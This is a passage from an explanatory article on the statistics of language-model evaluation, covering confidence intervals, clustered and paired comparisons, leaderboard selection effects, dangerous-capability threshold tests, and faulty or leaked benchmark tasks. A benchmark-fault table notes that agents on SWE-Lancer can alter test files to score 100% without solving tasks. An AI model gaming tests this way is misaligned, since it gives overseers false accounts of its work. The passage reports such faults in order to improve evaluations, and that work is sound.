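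Suppose the developer's model scores 80% and the correlation between answers in a group is 0.3. The ordinary variance of the average is 0.16/200 = 0.0008. The covariance between two answers in the same group is 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048. Each of the 200 questions has four others in its group, which makes 800 ordered pairs, so the correction adds 800 × 0.048/200² = 0.00096. The total variance is 0.00176, which gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 without the correction. For equal groups of *m* questions with correlation *ρ*, the corrected standard error is the ordinary one multiplied by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), which here is √2.2, or 1.48. The 200 questions give about as much precision as 91 independent ones.

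The correction can be far larger on real benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for clustering in Anthropic's models' results multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test, and by 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same maths questions in many languages. On DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the factor was 3.05. He concluded that Llama 3's confidence intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow.

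Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups, because a test with few groups contains little information about how groups differ. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of having few groups by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which many variants share one template. When the problems came from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

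Resampling whole templates, which has the same purpose as a clustered standard error, raised this to 85%. The method did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories. The intervals were right 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one.

Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and uses the shortcut formula to widen the ordinary interval. This brought the success rate of the intervals on concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. However, the maths experiment used only one small model, and the method fell well short when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

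An evaluator can avoid much of the problem by drawing questions from as many sources as possible. On GSM-Symbolic, going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

### When the test is small

The 95% interval also relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. The bell curve fits poorly when there are few questions, particularly if the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 28 of 30 questions correctly, the standard formula gives an interval from 84% to 102%. If it answers all 30 correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

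The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, avoids these results. It contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy rather than from the observed score. For 28 out of 30, it runs from about 79% to 98%. At a true accuracy of 79%, the standard error is about 7.5 points, so a score of 93% is just within 1.96 standard errors. The difference can matter for safety. If a model fails all 30 tasks in a test of dangerous skills, the standard formula puts its success rate at exactly 0%, but the Wilson interval goes up to 11%.

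*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the standard formula on simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy. Each experiment generated 80,000 datasets with between 3 and 100 questions. The standard intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should have, and so did intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed answers. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall grew as the tests got smaller, and specialised benchmarks often have only tens of questions.

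They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a description of how plausible each value is before the data come in, and updates it using the data. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, the updated belief after *S* correct answers out of *N* is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*. For 28 correct answers out of 30, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 79% to 98%, practically the same as the Wilson interval.

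So for a single score on independent questions, the choice between the two hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues think the Bayesian approach is more useful in complicated cases. When they simulated small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups, and not Miller's clustered standard error, gave intervals that contained the true score as often as they should. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian proposal, extends the approach to repeated runs and partial credit. It suggests that evaluators keep adding runs until the interval is as narrow as they decided in advance.

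The simulations may have favoured the Bayesian methods, because the simulated accuracies came from the same distribution used as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, but still treated all accuracies as equally plausible in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones and often did better. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use.

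*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a tool called evalstats, uses conventional, non-Bayesian methods but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for the Bayesian side. The paper treats the choice of method as much less important than the widespread failure to report any uncertainty.

A large test can also give an imprecise score if few of its tasks are near the limit of what the model can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, at 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Its test suite had 228 tasks, but only five were that long. If a model solved three out of five such tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 23% to 88%. Results on shorter tasks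 help to set the lower end of METR's interval, but the suite has too few long tasks to rule out a much longer horizon. The upper end is therefore more than three times the estimate, and adding a hundred one-hour tasks would do little to reduce it.

### Mixed models

The methods so far correct the error around a simple average. Another approach models how the answers come about. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a 2025 talk, recommends this over Miller's formulas, which it calls "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". The talk notes that statisticians have had suitable tools, generalized linear models, for half a century.

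Keller and colleagues use an extension called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that a language model answers a given question correctly, *a* is the language model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, can take any value while *p* stays between 0% and 100%. For an ability of 1.5, the chance of success is 92% on an easy question (*d* = −1), 82% on an average one (*d* = 0) and 62% on a hard one (*d* = 1). The statistical model treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Generalized accuracy is the average of *p* over the whole curve, so it also covers questions that nobody has written.

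This simple form assumes that the difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, and that a question that is hard for one language model is equally hard for the others, relative to their ability. Evaluators can relax some of these assumptions by adding terms, such as a shared difficulty for questions on the same passage. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, but notes that they also provide ways to check some of them.

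Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the methods they compared gave similar estimates but intervals of different widths. The ordinary formula, which does not use repeated runs, gave the widest intervals, an average that does use them gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some of that extra precision comes from the mixed model's assumptions, so an evaluator who gets them wrong could end up with a narrow interval centered on the wrong value. NIST claims the gain in precision only for statistical models that are "well specified".

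The difficulty estimates may be as useful as the narrower intervals. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than its physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may have been poor even for people. Either way, an evaluator who wants a test of a certain difficulty shouldn't rely on the labels. A question with an extreme estimate is also worth checking, because it may be faulty.

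The method also separates *B* from *W*. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the tables task, the models were more consistent on each question (lower *W*) but differed more from question to question (higher *B*). The reverse was true on the arguments task. More runs would therefore improve precision more on the arguments task, and more questions would improve it more on the tables task.

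The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a related Bayesian method, with software that evaluators can use. It arranges the data in levels, grouping runs by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain, such as coding or reasoning. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with Miller's method, which adjusts the variance for groups but does not model the levels themselves. HiBayES estimates all levels together and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where a group has few data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The institute recommends HiBayES for expensive tests of agents, which may have fewer than 20 data points.

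In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HiBayES estimated the model's accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES gave the two domains equal weight, so its overall estimate was midway between them. That is reasonable if coding and reasoning matter equally, but it is a choice about what to measure, and an evaluator could make it without a hierarchical model by averaging the two domain scores.

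The conventional formula gives 95% intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as those from Luettgau and colleagues' hierarchical model. With thousands of answers, the hierarchical model adds little precision to either score. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional standard errors are misleadingly narrow, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which is bound to be wider.

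Its advantage should be greatest when data are scarce, but the prior also has the most influence then. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior treats a gap of a few percentage points between domains as typical. The real gap was 37 points, and there were enough answers, thousands of them, to outweigh the prior. With only ten answers per domain, the model would have pulled the two estimates close together. Luettgau and colleagues reply to critics of priors that these choices are at least explicit and open to challenge, and they recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. An evaluator whose test has 20 data points should also report how much the result changes under a different prior.

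### Consistency between runs

*W* makes a score less precise, but the Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft regard it as worth measuring for its own sake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind their comment, defines the consistency of an agent's outcomes as the average over all tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. A task that the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, and a task it solves half the time counts as 0. Since (2*p̂* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p̂*(1 − *p̂*), the measure is 1 − 4*W*, with *W* calculated from the observed success rates. Model A, which always solved the same 70% of tasks, has a consistency of 1. Model B, with a 70% chance on every task, has a true consistency of 0.16.

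The study covers 15 models, including some from 2026 that were too new for the comment to NIST. The researchers ran each model five times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on each of 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict failure, again improved only a little. However, recent models were noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their actual success rate.

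Five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2. Five runs can't split evenly, so even the closest split, three to two, scores 0.04, and some tasks will have more lopsided splits by chance. Model B would average 0.33 instead of 0.16. An evaluator can remove this bias by multiplying the shortfall from 1 by *K*/(*K* − 1), or 5/4 for five runs. The bias doesn't undermine the main finding, since the agents' true consistency would be even lower. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. An accuracy of 70% on 26 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so the results on τ-bench might look quite different with other tasks. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark.

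Inconsistency should shrink as models improve, because an agent with an accuracy of 95% must have a consistency of at least 0.81. But even that agent might fail unpredictably on one task in twenty, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that the tolerable level of inconsistency depends on who checks the work. Occasional failures are more tolerable in a coding assistant than in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, because a programmer who reviews the assistant's code can catch them.

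In its comment, Princeton University therefore asks evaluators to report how results vary between runs on each task, along with the average and worst outcomes. For the two models that average 70%, a buyer would then know that Model A fails the same 60 tasks every time, so people could take over those tasks. With Model B, people would have to check everything.

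## When is a difference between two models' scores real?

Suppose the biology developer gives its new model, A, and the previous model, B, the same 500 questions. A answers 400 correctly (80%) and B answers 380 (76%). A may be better at questions of this kind, or these 500 may just have suited it.

Checking whether the two 95% intervals overlap is a common test, but it is too strict even for models that answered different questions, because two independent scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. A's interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and B's from 72.3% to 79.7%. These overlap, so many readers would put the gap down to chance. The standard error of the difference between independent scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), here √(1.79² + 1.91²), or 2.6 points. A gap above 5.1 points (1.96 standard errors) would be statistically significant, even though the intervals would overlap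 until the gap reached 7.2 points. Statistically significant here means that equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

A's lead of 4 points is 1.5 standard errors (*z* = 1.5), so it isn't significant by this calculation either. But the calculation doesn't account for both models answering the same questions.

### Comparing the models question by question

If a set of questions is unusually hard, both scores fall and the gap between them barely changes. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the two models' results on each question:

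| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 360 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 80 |

Each question scores +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. A's lead is the average score, (40 − 20)/500 = 0.04, or 4 points. The average squared score is 60/500 = 0.12, so the variance is 0.12 − 0.04², or 0.118. The standard error is √(0.118/500), or 1.5 points. That gives *z* = 2.6 and a 95% interval of 1 to 7 points for A's lead, so the lead is significant after all.

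The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where the covariance measures how much the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Here the variance is 0.160 + 0.182 − 2 × 0.112 = 0.118, about a third of what it would be if the models' results were unrelated. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and asks developers to publish paired differences with their standard errors. Readers can't calculate these standard errors from two published scores alone. They need both models' results on each question, or at least the correlation between the models' results.

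McNemar's test gives nearly the same answer. It leaves out the 440 questions that the models got both right or both wrong, since these don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the other 60 questions would be like a fair coin toss, and 60 tosses would split 40 to 20 or more unevenly only 1.3% of the time. This probability is the *p*-value. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, uses this exact version of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation, (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only one model got right. For 40 and 20 it gives 6.0, which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.014.

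McNemar's test works only for answers graded right or wrong, while the paired standard error also works for partial credit. Both assume the questions are independent. If the questions come in groups, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error from the per-question score differences.

Counting how many tests each model wins can be misleading, as Miller shows with invented data. One model leads by 2.5 points on a maths test with 5,000 questions, while the other leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual maths test. The second model wins two of the three tests, but only the first model's lead is statistically significant.

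### How many questions a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate how many questions it needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

An observed difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall short about half the time, and the test would miss it. A true difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) raises the chance of detection, or power, to 80%. With the variance of 0.118 from the example, detecting a true difference of 3 points with that power takes 2.8² × 0.118/0.03², or about 1,030 questions. Without pairing, it would take about 3,000. Miller gets 969 from slightly different assumptions and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

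Many benchmarks have between 30 and 200 questions, which is far too few to detect differences of this size. The table uses the same variance in every row, and its first row is only a rough estimate because the bell curve fits small tests poorly.

| Questions | Smallest observed difference that is significant | True difference detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 12.3 points | 17.6 points |
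| 100 | 6.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 200 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 500 | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,030 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

People sometimes confuse the two right-hand columns. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that effects below the detectable size can still be found, but are "more often missed than found". With 200 questions, a true difference of 3 points has about a 23% chance of reaching significance. When it does, the observed difference is at least 4.8 points, so a test this small that detects the improvement will also exaggerate it.

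The variance depends on how often the models' results differ, so two comparisons on the same benchmark can have different power. In the audit of video methods, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the systems behind the smaller gain disagreed less often. But similar systems tend to have similar scores. On *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 questions, the top five fine-tuned systems disagreed on 3.6% of questions on average. At a stricter significance level of 1%, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five was 2.8. For a single language, with about 26 questions, the smallest detectable difference could be as large as 34 points, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

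### Measuring the noise

For a single score, adding new questions usually improves precision more than repeating runs. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. Pairing the models' results question by question removes much of the variation between questions, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. It can't remove the variation in each model's answers from one run to the next, which is often the larger part of what remains.

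In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the inconsistency was typically larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, if two models each score about 50% and run once, an unpaired test needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. By Miller's formulas, going from one run to ten on a test with 198 questions similarly reduces the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

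In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a model in training attempted the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A paired comparison of single runs gave *z* = 1.7. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved states of the model) raised *z* to 3.5. The second figure is probably too high, because Wang didn't correct for the grouping of tasks by repository.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores, which is that the paired standard error is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the example of A and B, the paired standard error is 1.5 points and the ordinary one is 1.8. The rule applies to single runs of tests with right or wrong answers, and it is accurate enough to show that a one-point lead on 500 questions is very weak evidence of a real difference.

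Wang accepts that a test of agents can be small when the task is something like an important open problem, where a single success would be impressive. But once models solve some tasks and fail others, the usual statistics apply, even if nobody could solve the tasks by guessing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluator picked. Many papers run each task once and report improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could easily be noise.

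*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) checked whether published improvements in small models trained by other researchers to reason about mathematics would still appear under better testing. Such models are often evaluated on competition sets of 30 or 40 problems. Changing only the random seed moved scores by 5 to 15 points, and changing the computing hardware moved them by up to 8. The paper then tested all the models with the same software, using ten runs for the small sets.

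Most of the models made by training a version of DeepSeek-R1 further with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, showed no significant gain. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems. One variant, Open-RS2, averaged 31.3%, a gain of about 0.9 standard errors judging by the spread between runs. Another, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%, a gain of about 3.2 standard errors. These standard errors apply only to accuracy on those 30 problems. The case for DeepScaleR is stronger because it also did better on several other sets, including AIME 2025. Two other variants improved on the 2024 problems but not significantly on those from 2025.

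Hochlehnert and colleagues found that some of the progress was real. Reinforcement learning significantly improved some models that had not already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and training on worked solutions from larger models brought gains that held up on new problems. They recommend running each model at least ten times on small tests.

### Making many comparisons

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 tests of equally good models gives a false positive. If an evaluator runs 20 such tests independently, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair among seven models takes 21 tests. Those tests aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the exact probability is different, but it is still well above 5%.

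Several corrections deal with this by lowering the *p*-value that counts as significant. Suppose the five smallest *p*-values from 20 tests are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04, and the other 15 are above 0.05:

| Method | Cut-off | Significant results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.05 for every test | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for every test | 1 |
| Holm | 0.05/20 for the smallest *p*-value, 0.05/19 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
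| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.05 × *k*/20 for the *k*th smallest, accepting everything up to the largest *k* that passes | 4 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm always gives at least as many significant results as Bonferroni, so it is usually the better choice, although Bonferroni is easier to do by hand and to turn into confidence intervals. Both suit cases where one false claim would do real damage, such as a developer's announcement that its model beats five named rivals. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, applied Holm's correction to 90 comparisons between leading models and found 56 significant differences.

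The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits exploratory work, where an evaluator scans hundreds of results for ones worth following up and can tolerate a few false positives. It assumes the tests are independent or positively related. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied it jointly to 408 comparisons across models, languages and categories.

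The result of any correction depends on which tests the evaluator counts. A's lead over B, with a *p*-value of about 0.01, is convincing if it is the only comparison, but would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction if it is one of 20. It is therefore best to list the comparisons in the preregistration. Otherwise, a developer could run 20 benchmarks, report the five best results and correct only for those.

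Strict corrections can also be the wrong choice for safety. If an evaluator checks 20 dangerous skills for signs of an increase, the Bonferroni correction makes false alarms rarer but real increases easier to miss. A false alarm may lead only to a second round of testing, so the evaluator might do better to accept more false alarms and use new questions to retest any skill that seems to have increased.

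### Choosing the winner

Picking the highest of many scores creates a similar problem, even without a significance test. This applies to variants of a model as well as to prompts. With the 20 prompts tried on the biology questions, the best score was about 1.9 standard errors too high if the errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), which reduces it to 1.3 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.9.

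A public dispute about selective reporting arose over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4.

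To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Their simulations suggested large gains from private testing, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. As they acknowledge, several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

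Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new users voted. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were not meaningfully different. Willison, a software blogger, complained that an earlier reply had skipped the main point, that companies could choose the best result and hide the rest.

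Arena is right that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than chance would allow, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from that chance variation. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high if their errors were independent. That is more than Arena's estimate but less than in the simulations. If the winner then received as many new votes as it had in testing, the excess would halve. Some of the gain from private testing is legitimate, because a company that tests several variants may find one that really is better.

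Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This would help, but the rule doesn't cover a developer that tests exactly ten, and the best of ten equally good variants scores about 1.5 standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues wanted a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Publishing every score seems the better remedy, since readers could then judge the selection themselves.

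Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a model could have been chosen from before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. The answer depends on how correlated the variants are, which outsiders can't see. In their scenarios, choosing from 27 related variants required the same correction as choosing from 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model's lead would have remained significant after selection from about 13 to 17 moderately correlated variants, but not from 27.

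Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that one model on that leaderboard was better than a close neighbour in the ranking, and 391 were not significant even before any correction for hidden variants. Neighbours in a long ranking are bound to have similar scores, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The result doesn't show that models far apart in the ranking are equally good, and Yang and Chen stress that a lack of significance doesn't prove that there is no difference.

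A leader's score can be too high even if nobody hides anything, because luck helps a system reach first place. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models again and measuring how far each new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders among 173 systems scored 79.2%, which the researchers adjusted to 78.3%. They could not clearly separate the top 13 systems. On a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, the adjustment was 3.9 points, and they could not clearly separate the top 19.

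They checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the winner's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. They also found that the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. None of those seven would be convincing without a paired test, though some may still be real, because the previous record was probably too high as well and some of the error would cancel out.

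### When significance is the wrong question

With enough questions, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. A lead of 0.4 points on 50,000 questions is about as significant as a lead of 4 points on 500, but it would rarely be a reason to change models. Reports should give the size of the difference and its confidence interval, so that readers can decide whether even the upper end would matter to them.

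The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the developer tests A and B on only 50 questions. A gets four right that B misses, and B gets two right that A misses. A is again 4 points ahead, but the *p*-value is now 0.69. If the questions were about biological weapons, the developer might report that A was "not significantly" more capable than B. A company that wanted this result would have a reason to run a small test.

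A non-inferiority test removes that incentive. Medical researchers use these tests to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. The evaluator decides what increase in dangerous capability would matter, for example 3 points. The developer can claim that the new model is not meaningfully more dangerous only if the upper bound on the increase is below 3 points.

Suppose the new model scores 61% on 500 dangerous questions and the old one 60%, with the same variance as before. The increase is far from significant (*z* = 0.65). But its one-sided 95% upper bound is 1 + 1.645 × 1.54, or 3.5 points, so the developer can't claim that the increase is below 3 points. With these scores on 2,000 questions, the bound would be 2.3 points and the new model would pass. To have an 80% chance of passing if the two models are equally capable, the developer would need about (1.645 + 0.84)² ×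 0.118/0.03², or 810, questions.

The same reasoning applies when testing a single model against a threshold. If a safety policy requires a success rate below 20% on a set of dangerous tasks, the upper bound of the model's confidence interval has to be below 20%, not just its score. A model that solves 10 out of 100 tasks passes, because the upper bound of its one-sided 95% Wilson interval is 16%. A model that solves 2 out of 20 has the same score but fails, because its upper bound is 26%. Showing that a success rate is below 1% takes about 300 tasks with no successes.

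If a model must pass each of ten such tests before release, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. A model over the limit on any test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten. But a safe model may fail one by bad luck, which is another reason to use large tests.

Evaluators can't use statistics to decide whether the margin should be 3 points or 10, because that depends on how much harm an increase would do. They should set the margin before seeing the results and explain their choice. Small increases can also add up. If five successive updates each raise the score by 2 points, each could pass when compared with the previous version, even though the total increase is 10 points. Evaluators should therefore compare each new model with a fixed reference model as well as with the previous version.

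## How can a precise score still be wrong?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not for errors that push scores in one direction. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions in a biology benchmark. A model that knows every answer then scores about 90%. With 200 questions, the 95% interval is 90% plus or minus 4.2 points. With 20,000 questions, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, but the score is still ten points too low.

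### Faulty tasks and tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks, shows how hard such errors are to remove. Each task asks a model to fix a problem in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older tasks and filtering out the faulty ones, but many faults remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. Others checked for features that the description left out.

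OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The leading model had already reached 80.9%.

An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

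OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) were found to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same detailed review.

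The best score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 passes. Only 482 to 531 of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, and at least 105 if the engineers' lower count of sound tasks was right. Some of the broken tasks had lenient tests. On others, the model may have guessed what an unfair test required, or memorized it. So a broken task can lower one model's score without affecting another's.

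Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. Expert mathematicians had already reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample had found errors in only about one in 20. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap unless the subsample was tiny, so the reviewers probably missed errors that the later, AI-assisted review found.

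According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's statements, correcting the benchmark's errors raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Errors that affect all models equally do little harm to a ranking, but they matter much more if a developer has to compare a single score with a danger threshold.

Zhu and colleagues turned lessons from such cases into a checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks for agents. They looked for two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve its tasks only with the skill being tested, and outcome validity if the grader passes only real solutions. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. The table gives some of the effects.

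| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | On impossible requests, doing nothing counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can alter the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests cover too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unvalidated model grader | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
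| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

Two simple checks would catch several of these faults. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and a program that submits known correct solutions should score 100%. Running the do-nothing agent would have exposed the problem in τ-bench, and rerunning correct solutions every few months should have exposed the one in OSWorld. Neither check finds a test that rejects unusual but correct solutions, so somebody still has to read the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, engineers completed 1,430 reviews. At half an hour each, that would be about 715 hours of skilled work, although AI agents now make a first pass much cheaper.

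### Leaked questions

Data contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers use for training.

To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini could do so from a task's identification number alone.

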